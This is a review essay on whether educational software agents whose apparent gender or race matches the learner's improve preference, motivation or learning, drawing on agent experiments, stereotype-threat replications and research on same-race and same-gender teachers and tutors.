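# Matching educational agents to learners' gender and race: representation, stereotypes and fairness

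## What an educational agent is and why its apparent identity might matter

An educational agent, which researchers usually call a pedagogical agent, is a software character that teaches, coaches or studies with a learner. Its avatar is the visible figure that represents it. Most avatars look human, so most also appear to have a gender, an age and a race. Since the early 2000s, researchers have asked whether that apparent identity matters, such as whether a girl learning algebra does better with a tutor who looks like a woman, or a Black student with a tutor who looks Black. A software company can change a tutor's appearance far more easily than a school can change its teachers, so even a small benefit would be easy to obtain, and a small harm could reach many students.

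### Agents, avatars and roles

Not every agent looks human. *Education in the Era of Neurosymbolic AI* (2024) mentions a panda and a parrot among published examples. *Pedagogical agent design for K-12 education* (Zhang, Jaldi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 44 studies with school pupils, uses a scheme that sorts the designer's decisions into three levels. The designer first chooses a human or non-human character. Next come realism, animation, speech or printed text, and the character's role. Gender, ethnicity, age, clothing and intonation come last, as details. That order is a little misleading, because a designer who chooses a realistic human figure will find it hard to avoid giving it a gender and a skin colour.

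*The Impact of Pedagogical Agents' Gender on Academic Learning* (Armando, Ochs and Régner, 2022), a review of 59 articles, identifies three recurring roles for agents: expert, mentor and motivator. An expert supplies information, a motivator encourages the learner, and a mentor does some of both. Other agents pose as fellow students, and a few play the pupil, so that the learner has to explain the material to them.

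In older agents, a drawn figure delivers lines that the designers wrote in advance. In newer tutors, a language model writes the words while separate software draws the face. *Avatar-Based Conversational AI Assistants in Engineering Education* (2026) describes a chemical engineering course in which students carry out an audit as an exercise. From the spring of 2026, they could question a talking human figure instead of a teacher or a text chatbot. An OpenAI model supplies the answers, and a virtual-reality company built the figure and the room around it. Because the two parts are separate, a developer can change the face without changing the teaching, which makes identity easier to study and easier to sell as an option.

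"Avatar" can also mean the figure that represents the user in a game or virtual world. People tend to act in line with how that figure looks, which psychologists call the Proteus effect. In one early experiment, people with taller avatars proposed splits of money that favoured themselves more. Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine (2024), in *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, cite two meta-analyses with an average correlation of 0.24. These findings are only weak evidence about how an agent's appearance affects the learners it teaches, because being represented by a figure is a different experience from being taught by one.

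### How much an on-screen agent helps

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have mostly found a small benefit from educational agents. They usually report this benefit as g, the gap between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. With a g of 0.20, the average student taught with an agent would outscore about 58 per cent of students taught without one.

*How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (2013) pooled 43 studies with 3,088 participants and found that agents had a small but significant effect on learning. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* (2021) reported an effect size of 0.20. In *Multimedia Learning with Animated Pedagogical Agents*, Mayer and Fiorella (2021) reported effect sizes of 0.23 on retention tests (recalling what was taught) and 0.45 on transfer tests (using it on new problems).

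The current estimate is higher for school pupils. *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025) is the largest synthesis so far. Zhang and colleagues, who cited the manuscript before its publication, give its effect sizes as g = 0.42 for learning and g = 0.48 for motivation. These estimates are little help in deciding which agent to build. *Designing and Learning With Pedagogical Agents*, an overview of 17 earlier reviews, found small positive effects on learning and motivation but no basis for saying how to design an agent for a given setting.

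Meta-analyses of AI tutors measure the effect of the whole tutor, so the gains they report may come entirely from the explanations rather than the tutor's appearance. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a g of 0.401 across 27 studies of tutors built on generative AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students' Learning?*, presented in April 2026, reported 0.255 overall and only 0.067 for interventions shorter than a week. In an experiment by Bakhtiari, Suriano and Grasso (2026), described in *AI avatars in education*, 24 students who talked with a human-like avatar averaged 10.63 out of 20 on a knowledge test, against 8.92 for 24 who studied the same topic on the internet. That difference may also come entirely from the explanations, because no group used the same language model without a face.

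*ELEVATE* (2026) summarises a 2025 museum experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the visible figure. Visitors got text labels, a chatbot, or an avatar guide that ran on a language model. They were most engaged with the avatar but learned about the same amount in all three conditions. In *How Embodiment Changes AI Tutoring* (2026), students at two European universities rated their avatar tutor's voice as more helpful than its visible figure.

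If adding an entire character improves learning by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, changing that character's race or gender will probably improve it by less. The improvement could be larger if the original character was harming learning.

### What theory predicts about identity

The broadest idea is the media equation, the claim by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass that people respond to computers and other media with the social habits they use on each other. Armando and colleagues rely on a version of it when they apply research on human teachers to agents. If it holds, an agent's gender or race should affect learners to some degree as a teacher's does. Zhang and colleagues draw on a theory in which more and stronger social cues, such as gaze, gesture and facial expression, activate more of the learner's social expectations. By that theory, a talking video tutor should produce larger identity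 effects than a still cartoon. The media equation does not predict which identity would help which learners.

In experiments in the 1960s, the psychologist Donn Byrne found that people liked a stranger more when they believed the stranger shared their attitudes. Researchers on educational agents extend this similarity-attraction hypothesis to appearance, predicting that learners will prefer agents who look like members of their own group, such as women preferring agents who look like women. This is a stretch, because sharing a skin colour is different from sharing an opinion. The hypothesis is also about liking, so it applies to learning only if students work harder for a tutor they like.

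Albert Bandura's social learning theory concerns what people learn by watching others. Seeing someone succeed at a task can raise an observer's self-efficacy, the belief that he or she could succeed at it too, and should raise it more when the observer identifies with that person. *Impact of educational agents on student's learning outcomes* (Xu, Cao and Wu, 2026) uses the theory to explain gains in motivation. The theory implies that an agent's identity should matter most when the learner doubts his or her own ability and the agent visibly does the task rather than only reading out definitions. Learners may also identify with an agent for reasons other than gender and race. For example, a fellow beginner who struggles and then succeeds may be easier to identify with than a flawless expert of the learner's own race.

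Stereotype threat, a narrower idea still, is the proposed drop in performance when people fear confirming a negative stereotype of their group. Armando and colleagues describe a mechanism in which this fear produces negative thoughts that take up working memory, leaving less for the problem. Reading about a successful role model before a test may reduce the effect, and they suggest that an agent could serve as the role model. A female agent presenting mathematics should therefore help women, whom the stereotype targets, but do little for men.

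Social role theory, which the psychologist Alice Eagly developed in the 1980s, holds that people see men and women concentrated in different jobs and infer that each sex has the traits those jobs require. On this view, learners would judge an agent by how well its apparent group fits its role, regardless of whether it resembles them. Male and female learners alike would see a male engineer as more expert and a female counsellor as warmer. This would create a conflict for designers, because the agent that best fits students' expectations would also confirm their stereotypes.

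An objection to all of these is that a face may take attention from the lesson. *The interaction effect of pedagogical agent and emotional feedback on effective learning* explains that an agent is a burden under both cognitive load theory and interference theory, because working memory is limited and the agent is usually irrelevant to the task. A more appealing face could then be a greater burden. The evidence is mixed. In the 2021 meta-analysis, two-dimensional agents tended to help more (0.38) than three-dimensional ones (0.11), which fits the objection. *How Embodiment Changes AI Tutoring* coded 341 student messages and found that the avatar drew some of them off the subject, towards the character itself and whether it was human. Yet Bakhtiari and colleagues found no significant difference in the mental effort that students reported, and *The facts about the effects of pedagogical agents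 on learners' cognitive load* describes earlier results as inconsistent.

### How well stereotype threat has held up

Much of the case for role-model agents relies on stereotype threat, but the evidence for it in women's mathematics performance is now weak. Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran eight direct replications of a well-known 2005 experiment in which women did worse on a mathematics test when told that it measured gender differences. The original study, with 45 women, estimated the effect at −0.82 standard deviations. The replications, with 822 women, estimated it at −0.006, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.15 to 0.14, which excludes a moderate effect.

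In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Murphy (2026), a social psychologist who has worked on stereotype threat for more than twenty years, defends the theory. She distinguishes the experience of threat, which she considers nearly universal, from underperformance, which she expects only when the student feels judged by the stereotype, the stakes are high and the test is very hard. She also cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effects of gender stereotypes have weakened over time while those of racial stereotypes persist. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary, also calls for conditions of this kind, but argues that they should be stated in advance and then tested. This seems right, since the theory is no help to someone designing a tutor if every failed replication can be explained away afterwards.

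The question is still open for race. Alston, Darity and colleagues ran experiments at a historically Black university in which they varied the reminder of the stereotype and whether a Black woman or a white man ran the session. They found little evidence of an effect with either experimenter. These experiments are about as close as research on stereotype threat comes to testing an agent's identity, though students at such a university may be less exposed to the stereotype than Black students elsewhere. The Psychological Science Accelerator planned a much larger test, *PSA005*, which would recruit about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites and compare several ways of raising and lowering threat. Murphy wrote in 2026 that a very large study of Black students was still in progress.

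Some new studies do find a stereotype threat effect. Kelly, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotype threat effects on deaf and hard-of-hearing college students' mathematics performance*, tested 496 students. Deaf and hard-of-hearing students scored lower after reading that hearing students do better on such tests than after reading that they do not. The experiment had no neutral group, so we cannot tell whether the first message lowered scores, the second raised them, or both. For now, it is reasonable to think that stereotype threat does little to lower women's mathematics scores, and so a female agent could do little to raise them by reducing that threat. The agent might still affect whether women feel they belong in mathematics, which the replications did not measure.

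### Four outcomes that can come apart

Studies of agents measure four things, and reports often run them together:

- **Preference:** which agent a learner picks from a set.
- **Ratings:** how credible, engaging, human-like and helpful the learner finds an agent, usually on a questionnaire. Researchers call these persona ratings.
- **Beliefs:** what the learner thinks about self and subject afterwards, including self-efficacy, interest, and stereotypes about who belongs in the field.
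- **Learning:** scores on tests of retention or transfer.

There is no reason to expect all four to change together. A pupil can choose the agent that looks most fun and learn no more from it than from another. A ten-minute session can easily change how a pupil rates an agent, while a test score depends on what the pupil already knew and how good the explanation was. Zhang and colleagues report several studies in which pupils' gender or ethnicity affected their view of an agent but had no consistent effect on learning.

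Even if students like a matching agent more, the resulting gain in learning can be much smaller. In a hypothetical example, suppose a matching agent raises liking by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of liking raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations. The gain in learning is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. A two-group experiment would need more than 8,000 students to detect that gain reliably, but only about 350 to detect the change in liking.

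### What counts as a matching effect

A matching agent is one whose apparent gender, race or ethnicity is the same as the learner's. A matching effect is the difference in an outcome caused by using a matching agent instead of a non-matching one. An experiment needs at least two groups of learners and two kinds of agent to find this effect. The table gives invented average test scores, out of 100, for three imaginary experiments.

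| Imaginary experiment | Learners | Agent looks female | Agent looks male | Gain from female-looking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent is better for everyone | Women | 70 | 64 | +6 |
| | Men | 72 | 66 | +6 |
| Matching helps everyone | Women | 70 | 64 | +6 |
| | Men | 66 | 72 | −6 |
| Matching helps women only | Women | 70 | 64 | +6 |
| | Men | 72 | 72 | 0 |

When one agent is better for everyone, women and men both gain six points from the female-looking agent, which statisticians call a main effect of the agent. Matching has no effect on average, because the matching cells average (70 + 66) / 2 = 68 and the non-matching cells average (64 + 72) / 2 = 68. When matching helps everyone, each agent averages 68 across all learners, so there is no main effect of the agent. But the matching cells average 71 and the non-matching cells 65. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of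 the agent depends on who the learner is. When matching helps women only, there is also an interaction, but the average matching effect is three points, half as large.

The women's scores are identical in all three experiments. A researcher who recruited only women would see a six-point advantage for the female-looking agent each time and could not tell a matching effect from an agent that works better for everyone. This problem applies to two of the engineering experiments that Armando and colleagues review, which had only female participants.

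The theories predict different ones of these patterns. Similarity-attraction implies that matching helps everyone, at least for preference and ratings. Stereotype threat implies the one-sided pattern, and only in subjects where the stereotype applies. Social role theory implies a main effect, although the favoured agent may change with the subject. If a face is only a distraction, learners should learn equally well from both agents unless one draws more attention.

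One-sided effects are also hard to detect because the average matching effect is half the benefit to women. An experiment needs about four times as many participants to find that average effect as it would if everyone gained six points from the same agent. Differences between groups of learners can also mislead. In the stereotype-threat replications, women scored 0.37 standard deviations below men, a clear main effect of gender, but the threatening instructions did not significantly change the gap.

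Many experiments use only one female and one male agent, so even a real main effect may have little to do with gender. For example, one agent's voice may be clearer. An interaction between agent gender and learner gender is safer evidence, because both groups of learners see the same two agents and any advantage that affects everyone equally cancels out. However, one drawing could still have a quirk that appeals more to women than to men. Researchers can address this by testing several agents of each gender.

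## Evidence from human teachers and tutors who match their students

Most of the case for matching agents to learners comes from research on people. Since the 1990s, economists and education researchers have studied whether students do better with teachers of their own race or gender, often using school records that cover far more students than any experiment with agents. They have found that Black students in the United States mostly do better with Black teachers, though the effects on test scores are small. The results for gender are mixed. Designers also need to know why matching helps when it does, because an agent can copy a teacher's looks without copying what the teacher does.

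### Test scores and the problem of sorting

Schools do not assign teachers to students at random. Black teachers tend to work in schools with more Black students, and those schools are often poorer, so a raw comparison of matched and unmatched students would mix the effect of the teacher with the effect of the school. Students' individual characteristics can also be related to which teachers they get. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education describes a study in which students with lower achievement and more experience of school discipline were more likely to have Black teachers.

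Egalite, Kisida and Winters (2015), in *Representation in the classroom*, dealt with this by comparing each student with himself or herself in other years. Their records covered 2.9 million Florida students and 92,000 teachers in grades 3 to 10. In simplified form, their model is:

score = student's own baseline + b × match + other factors

Match is 1 in a year when teacher and student are of the same race or ethnicity, and 0 otherwise. The other factors include the teacher's experience and average effectiveness. The baseline, which economists call a student fixed effect, absorbs whatever stays the same about a student from year to year, such as family background. If a girl scores 0.12 standard deviations above average in years with a matching teacher and 0.10 in other years, she contributes the difference, 0.02, to the estimate of b. The 59 per cent of students who always or never had a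 matching teacher contribute nothing to it.

The estimated effect of having a teacher of the same race or ethnicity was 0.008 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.001 in reading. In mathematics, the gain was 0.019 for Black students, 0.041 for Asian students and 0.007 for white students. Hispanic students scored slightly lower with Hispanic teachers, by 0.007 in mathematics and 0.011 in reading. Egalite and colleagues advise caution about the Hispanic results because Florida's Hispanic population includes people of Caribbean, Mexican, and Central and South American origin, so a "match" may pair two people with little in common. A single Hispanic-looking agent designed for all of these students would have the same problem.

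These effects are very small. A gain of 0.02 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and a simple two-group experiment would need nearly 80,000 students to detect it reliably. In *Education without Representation*, Kisida and Egalite reply that the gains could compound over several years, and that self-efficacy and aspirations are more likely to change than test scores. The second point is stronger, since teachers' effects on test scores usually fade.

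A fixed effect also cannot remove things that change from year to year. If a child gets a matching teacher in the same year that her parents divorce, the estimate will combine the effects of the two. Random assignment solves this problem. Project STAR, a class-size experiment that began in Tennessee in the 1980s, randomly assigned both students and teachers to classrooms within each school (Education Next, *The Race Connection*). Using its data, *Teachers, Race, and Student Achievement in a Randomized Experiment* (Dee, 2004) found that an own-race teacher raised scores by 4 to 5 percentile points in mathematics and 3 to 6 in reading. Near the middle of the score distribution, four percentile points is about 0.1 standard deviations, several times the Florida estimate for Black students. The Tennessee children were younger and their schools poorer, which may explain some of the difference.

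Not every study finds a benefit from matching. KQED's *Black and white teachers from HBCUs are better math instructors, study finds* reports on eight years of North Carolina data in which Black pupils in grades 3 to 5 did as well with white teachers as with Black ones. They did better in mathematics with teachers who had trained at a historically Black college or university, a quarter of whom were white.

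Students also tend to get higher course grades when their teacher matches them. *An Older College Professor Like Me* cites Harbatkin (2021), a study of course grades in schools, among the research that finds better results with same-race teachers. Campbell and Carrell (2015), in *TAs Like Me*, found the same for teaching assistants at a Californian university. The university assigned the assistants only after students had enrolled, so students could not choose a course for its assistant. But grades are harder to interpret than test scores because the person who teaches the class often awards them, so a higher grade may reflect more learning or kinder marking.

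### Effects years later

The largest effects appear years after the class ends. In *The Long-Run Impacts of Same-Race Teachers*, Gershenson, Hart and colleagues (2022) followed the Tennessee children until they were about 30. Because some children had switched classes or left their schools during the experiment, the team predicted each child's teachers from the original random assignment and estimated effects only from differences in those predictions. Having at least one Black teacher between kindergarten and third grade made Black students 6 percentage points more likely to enrol in college and 9 points more likely to finish high school.

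The college enrolment result is firmer than the high school graduation result. Graduation records are missing for 63 per cent of the Black students, and the estimated effect ranges from 1 to 10 points depending on how the researchers fill the gaps. Nearly all the extra college enrolment was in two-year colleges, and there was no detectable rise in degrees. Having a Black teacher did not significantly change White students' long-run results, which counts against the idea that the Black teachers were simply better at their jobs.

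Gershenson and colleagues then studied more than 100,000 Black students in North Carolina who had not been randomly assigned to teachers. They compared year groups in the same school, some of which happened to have a larger share of Black teachers. Among Black boys who were poor throughout their school years, a rise of 10 percentage points in that share cut the dropout rate by just under one percentage point, from a base of about 18 per cent. Teacher race could have this effect even if it made no difference to test scores in the same state. In the Tennessee data, better scores and attendance together accounted for only about a third of the effect on college enrolment.

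### A randomised trial with tutors

Tutors resemble educational agents more closely than classroom teachers do. In *The Impact of Tutor Gender Match on Girls' STEM Interest*, Bleiberg, Robinson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 422 ninth-grade algebra students at five New England high schools to 23 female or male tutors. The tutors worked with one to three students at a time during the school day. At the end of the year, girls with female tutors scored 0.73 standard deviations higher than girls with male tutors on three questions about the usefulness of mathematics and their interest in a degree or career in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Boys' interest did not depend on the tutor's gender. This pattern would be expected if girls lack role models in mathematics and boys do not.

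An effect of 0.73 is very large, but only 48 per cent of the students answered the survey, and its three questions were loosely related. The evidence on achievement is weaker. About 56 per cent of girls with female tutors earned a C-minus or better, compared with 52 per cent of girls with male tutors. With roughly 105 girls in each group, a simple comparison has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a four-point gap could easily be chance. The published analysis adjusts for earlier grades, but it uses variation among five schools to calculate its margin of error, and five is too few for that method to be reliable. The tutoring company's mathematics test showed no significant difference.

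The company could not hire enough local tutors, so two schools had in-person tutors and three had online tutors. The effect on girls' interest was 0.62 in person and 0.31 online, and the online effect was not statistically significant. If female tutors influence girls less online than in person, a drawn female agent may influence them even less. However, the in-person and online schools may have differed in other ways. Both figures are also oddly below the overall effect of 0.73, which suggests that the estimates are sensitive to the details of the statistical model.

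Robinson does not recommend matching tutors to students by gender or race. She told Education Week (2025) that it could have negative effects elsewhere, and that the finding may show how rarely girls see themselves in these fields. Korean research, summarised by Giving Compass, found one such effect in a school system that randomly assigns students and teachers to classes. Female teachers widened the test-score gap between girls and boys, partly by raising girls' scores and partly by lowering boys'. A teacher who matches some students in a class does not match others, but software avoids this particular conflict because it can show each student a different tutor.

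### Why a matching teacher might help

Blazar points out in *How and Why Do Black Teachers Benefit Students?* that there is little causal research on how Black teachers interact with their students. The possible explanations for these teachers' effects are therefore less certain than the effects themselves, and more than one may be true.

Teachers' expectations of students and decisions about them vary with race. Gershenson and colleagues describe evidence that white teachers are more optimistic about white students' prospects than about Black students', and that students benefit from a teacher's optimism. In *Who believes in me?*, Gershenson, Holt and Papageorge (2016) study how matching affects these expectations. Egalite and colleagues cite a finding that the odds of a teacher calling a student inattentive are 33 per cent higher when the two are of different races. In *Exposure to Same-Race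 Teachers and Student Disciplinary Outcomes for Black Students*, Lindsay and Hart found that Black students with same-race teachers had lower rates of exclusionary discipline, such as suspension.

An agent's appearance alone cannot reproduce the benefits of matching, because they come from how the teacher sees the student. Changing the agent's face does not change how a tutoring program marks work, gives hints or chooses exercises. If those decisions are biased, a friendly face that matches the student's gender or race could make the bias harder to notice.

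Teachers from a student's own community may use shared cultural knowledge to read the student's behaviour more accurately and choose examples that make sense to the student. In American schools that had assigned teachers at random, same-race teachers communicated more effectively with Black students, mainly because they explained things better (Kurylo, 2021, *The Impact of Same-Race Teachers on Student Behavioral Outcomes*). A later version, *The Impact of Same-Race Teachers* (2022), suggests that training other teachers in culturally relevant methods may help in the short term. Evidence from white teachers who graduated from historically Black colleges in North Carolina suggests the same, although people who choose those colleges may already teach differently.

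If a white teacher can learn this knowledge, a designer can put it into a lesson's examples and explanations, whatever the agent looks like. Matching the agent's face to the learner without changing the lesson does not add this knowledge.

Students may aim higher after meeting someone like themselves who has succeeded, an effect called **role modelling**. The best evidence for it is that a teacher's gender matters as well as race. In North Carolina, the share of Black male teachers affected poor Black boys' plans to attend a four-year college more than three times as much as the share of Black female teachers did, though this difference is only marginally significant. Black girls' plans responded only to the share of Black female teachers. Teaching skill alone would not easily explain this pattern. In the study that Diverse: Issues In Higher Education describes, having more than one Black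 teacher added only a marginal benefit, which also fits role modelling because one example may be enough to show a child what is possible. An agent might reproduce part of this effect if students accept a drawn character as an example.

A student who expects unfair treatment may relax on seeing a teacher from the same group, before that teacher has done anything. Appearance alone could produce this relief, so the relief is the most promising mechanism for educational agents.

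In Germany, Frühauf, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023) used a method much like changing an agent's identity to test the question in their title, *Does an immigrant teacher help immigrant students cope with negative stereotypes?* One actress recorded a vocabulary lesson both as Merve Yıldırım, whose parents came from Turkey, and as Julia Schmidt, whose parents came from another part of Germany. In each role, she told some viewers that learning on this task had differed between students who speak only German at home and those who also speak another language, and told others that it had not. The 527 pupils, aged about 15, took a test of 15 difficult German words before and after studying them.

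The researchers also showed the videos to 468 trainee teachers, who thought the Turkish-origin teacher would seem less biased to pupils. They gave her 3.69 and the German-origin teacher 3.15 on a five-point scale where higher means less biased. The pupils themselves saw no significant difference. Pupils who spoke Turkish at home learned no more from the Turkish-origin teacher, and the remark about group differences did not significantly lower their scores, whichever teacher made it. The remark seemed to harm pupils with other home languages, but only when the Turkish-origin teacher made it. The researchers had predicted harm from the German-origin teacher instead.

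This was one short lesson with one actress, and since the remark hardly affected the Turkish-speaking pupils, a matching teacher had little harm to prevent. But longer contact has not produced a benefit in Germany either. In a study of 9,262 ninth-graders cited by Frühauf and colleagues, immigrant students with an immigrant teacher did worse in reading and no better in listening or spelling. Trainee teachers may be wrong about what reassures pupils, and software designers could easily make the same mistake. A student who worries about bias in a tutoring program also has reason to worry about the company that built it, and the agent's face gives no information about that company.

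### Whether a drawn face can be an example

The main objection to agents as role models is that a drawn face has no life history. Frühauf and colleagues explain the value of minority teachers partly by their careers, which show that their background did not keep them from succeeding. In an earlier version of their paper, Gershenson and colleagues formally define role-model effects as providing information. A Black child who has never met a Black graduate may conclude that college is not for people like him, and a Black teacher is evidence that he is wrong. A drawn Black teacher does not provide this evidence, because it has never been to college.

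Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the objection precise. Suppose a student thinks college is equally likely to be open or closed to people like her, and she has a 40 per cent chance of meeting a Black teacher if it is open and a 10 per cent chance if it is closed. After meeting one, she should raise her estimate that college is open from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8. A company can draw a Black tutor just as easily in either case, so seeing one is equally likely whether college is open or closed, and her estimate should stay at 0.5.

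The best reply is that examples do more than supply evidence. A girl may never have considered engineering, rather than having decided it was closed to her. A fictional engineer could bring it to mind, as a character in a novel might, without proving anything about the world. The media equation also gives some reason to expect students to respond to an agent as a person even when they know it is a drawing. This reply seems right about prompting interest, but it is weaker for a student who doubts that people like her really succeed, because she needs a true story.

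A designer could give an agent a biography by basing it on a real engineer and having it recount her career. Such an agent may well inspire students, but the inspiration would then come from the biography, and a video of the engineer herself might work better. Another reply is that students can infer from a company's choice of characters whom it had in mind as users. That choice can be informative when every student sees the same characters, but not when the program automatically gives each student a matching face, because students from every group would then see one.

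A drawn agent may also be a poor substitute for a teacher's relationship with a student. Zhao, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Race and Gender of Pedagogical Agents in Multimedia Learning*, found that college students learned about as much from drawn agents as from a filmed human giving the same chemistry lesson, but felt a stronger social connection with the human. If long-run benefits depend on that connection, students taught by an agent will miss much of them even when its explanations are as good as a teacher's. A matching agent is therefore more likely to raise a student's interest in a subject than her test score, and probably by much less than the 0.73 standard deviations in the tutoring trial.

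## Which agents students choose, and whether choosing helps them learn

In EdSurge's *Do Chatbot Tutors Work Better When They're Upbeat — and Female?* (2023), the psychologist Richard Mayer suggests that students may one day choose the gender and race of an AI tutor, as people already choose Siri's gender and accent. Researchers have let students choose among educational agents since at least 2003. Most schoolchildren pick an agent of their own gender. Choices by race are less consistent, and there is little evidence that choosing an agent improves learning.

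### What random choices would produce

Some students will match their agent by chance, so a matching rate is informative only when compared with the rate expected from random choice. In *Students' Choice of Animated Pedagogical Agents in Science Learning*, Moreno and Flowerday (2006) offered college students ten agents for a science lesson, a man and a woman from each of five ethnic groups. Students could choose to have no agent, but none did. A student who belongs to one of the five groups and picks at random will match the agent's gender half the time, its ethnicity a fifth of the time, and both a tenth of the time.

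How often students would match an agent by chance depends on which agents they are offered. In *Which Pedagogical Agent do Learners Choose?*, Baylor, Shen and Huang (2003) offered 183 undergraduates eight agents that varied by gender, race (Black or white) and drawing style (realistic or cartoon). A Black or white student choosing at random would pick an agent of their own race half the time, and one of their own race and gender a quarter of the time. If 30 per cent of students picked an agent of their own race, that would be more than chance with the ten-agent set but far less than chance with the eight-agent one.

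The agents on offer can also make a match by chance more likely for one gender. *Investigating the impact of pedagogical agent gender matching and learner choice* (Ozogul, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) began with a survey of 77 middle-school pupils, who saw pictures of a boy, a girl and an older man and said which one they would want to teach them about electric circuits. A random pick would match a boy's gender two-thirds of the time and a girl's only one-third. The girl got 36 votes, the boy 28 and the man 13, but those totals do not show who voted for whom. The survey also asked pupils to choose between a girl and a boy as tutor, where a random pick would match any pupil's gender half the time. On that question, 76 per cent of girls and 77 per cent of boys chose their own gender.

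Black and white students can match at different rates even when their own race doesn't affect their choice, because one set of agents may appeal more to everyone. Suppose the Black agents on a two-race menu are better drawn, and 60 per cent of students of each race pick one. Black students will then match 60 per cent of the time and white students only 40 per cent. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether Black students pick the Black agents more often than white students do, not just compare the two groups' matching rates.

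### Gender and age

The clearest preference is among schoolchildren, who tend to choose agents of their own gender. In the second experiment by Ozogul and colleagues, 170 middle-school pupils chose among a boy, a girl, an older man and an older woman before a lesson on circuits. An agent of the pupil's own gender was chosen by 151 (89 per cent), and a young agent by 144 (85 per cent). The young agent of the pupil's own gender was chosen by 128 (75 per cent), three times the rate expected by chance.

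The popularity of one agent cannot explain how often pupils chose an agent of their own gender. Girls were 53 per cent of the pupils, and the two female agents received 55 per cent of the picks. If pupils had ignored their own gender, about 50 per cent would still have picked an agent that matched it (0.53 × 0.55 + 0.47 × 0.45).

Johnson, DiDonato and Reisslein (2013), in *Animated agents in K-12 engineering outreach*, asked a similar question across a wider range of ages. They showed 565 pupils a short introduction to engineering in which a young woman, a young man, an older woman and an older man each presented one field. The pupils then said which of the four they wanted as an engineering tutor. The table combines the answers of boys and girls.

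| School level | Pupils | Chose own gender | Chose a young agent | Chose both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Elementary (average age 10) | 223 | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| Middle (average age 12) | 200 | 88% | 76% | 66% |
| High (average age 15) | 141 | 70% | 71% | 48% |

In elementary school, 91 per cent of girls chose a female agent and 89 per cent of boys chose a male one. In high school, the figures were 74 and 67 per cent. The researchers had considered that girls might choose male agents, because children who are asked to draw an engineer usually draw a man.

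Other studies fit this decline with age. Kim and Wei (2011), in *The impact of learner attributes and learner choice in an agent-based environment*, studied 210 white and Hispanic high-school students learning algebra. According to Ozogul and colleagues, 79 per cent of the students who could choose an agent picked one of their own gender. The college students in Moreno and Flowerday's experiment showed no significant preference for their own gender. Johnson and colleagues suggest that students become more interested in the opposite sex as they get older. That may be right, but the college students could also choose among five ethnicities, so they had more than gender to consider. The comparison between school levels is better evidence of a decline with age, because pupils of every age saw the same four agents.

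The preference for young agents is harder to interpret because, in both engineering studies, the young agents wore casual clothes and the older ones dressed like teachers. Pupils who picked a young agent may have been responding to the clothes rather than the age. When asked separately about clothing, 61 per cent of the 77 surveyed pupils preferred an agent in "cool" clothes, only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

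### Race and ethnicity

Minority students have chosen agents of their own group more consistently than white students. In the eight-agent study, Baylor and colleagues found that Black undergraduates were significantly more likely to choose an agent of their own race, and also more likely to view the chosen agent positively after learning from it. Moreno and Flowerday found that students of colour chose agents of their own ethnicity more often than white students did, although students as a whole showed no preference for same-ethnicity agents. Kim and Wei found that both white and Hispanic students favoured agents of their own group.

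One plausible reason for the difference is that white American students have usually had many white teachers, so a white agent is nothing new to them, whereas Black students may have had very few Black teachers. But the gap that Moreno and Flowerday found could also have arisen if all students found the drawings of the white agents less appealing, since white students would then choose a matching agent less often. Kim and Wei's result is harder to explain this way, because one agent's general popularity could not lead both groups to favour their own ethnicity.

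Students also have to recognise a match before they can prefer it. *Recognizing and Relating to the Race/Ethnicity and Gender of Animated Pedagogical Agents* (Zhao et al., 2023) reports that people identify Black and white agents well but are less accurate with Asian, Indian and Hispanic ones. A student who wants a matching agent may therefore pick the wrong one from a menu with many ethnicities, which would make the preference look weaker than it is. Some menus offer most students no agent of their own race. Johnson and colleagues' four agents were all white, but only about a third of the pupils were, so for most pupils a "matching" agent matched only in gender.

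*Users' preference for and perception of animated pedagogical agents* (Cheney, 2014) found that online raters did not prefer the agent of their own race and gender or rate it higher. The raters were 120 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They judged four agents: a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Their ratings did depend on how their own race and gender combined with the agent's, in a pattern similar to one found in earlier research on how students evaluate teachers.

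In an earlier thesis on the same data, *Users' Preference for and Perception of Animated Pedagogical Agents*, Cheney (2012) adds that the agents were professors and that stereotypes about Black and white professors may have guided the ratings. That explanation is closer to social role theory, in which people judge an agent by how well it fits its job, than to similarity-attraction. The agent's role may matter because a child choosing a study companion might want someone like herself, while an adult judging a professor might look for someone who fits their idea of a professor. But the raters were also older than the pupils in the school studies and were not choosing a tutor for a course, so the role is only one of several possible explanations.

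### The reasons students give

Students look for more than resemblance when they choose an agent. Baylor and colleagues found that students most often chose an agent for its demeanour, meaning how it seemed likely to behave. Women were more likely than men to choose a cartoon agent, and more likely to base their choice on past experience with human instructors.

In the survey of 77 pupils, 16 of the 36 who picked the girl gave her gender as a reason, and nearly all of those 16 were girls. Only 3 of the 28 who picked the boy mentioned that he was male. All 13 who picked the older man said he would teach well, compared with 14 of the 36 who picked the girl and 13 of the 28 who picked the boy. Some pupils wanted a tutor of their own gender for comfort or likeness, but one wrote that "boys are better than girls". A preference for a matching agent can therefore be a prejudice against the others,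 and letting pupils choose from a menu would satisfy that prejudice as readily as any other preference.

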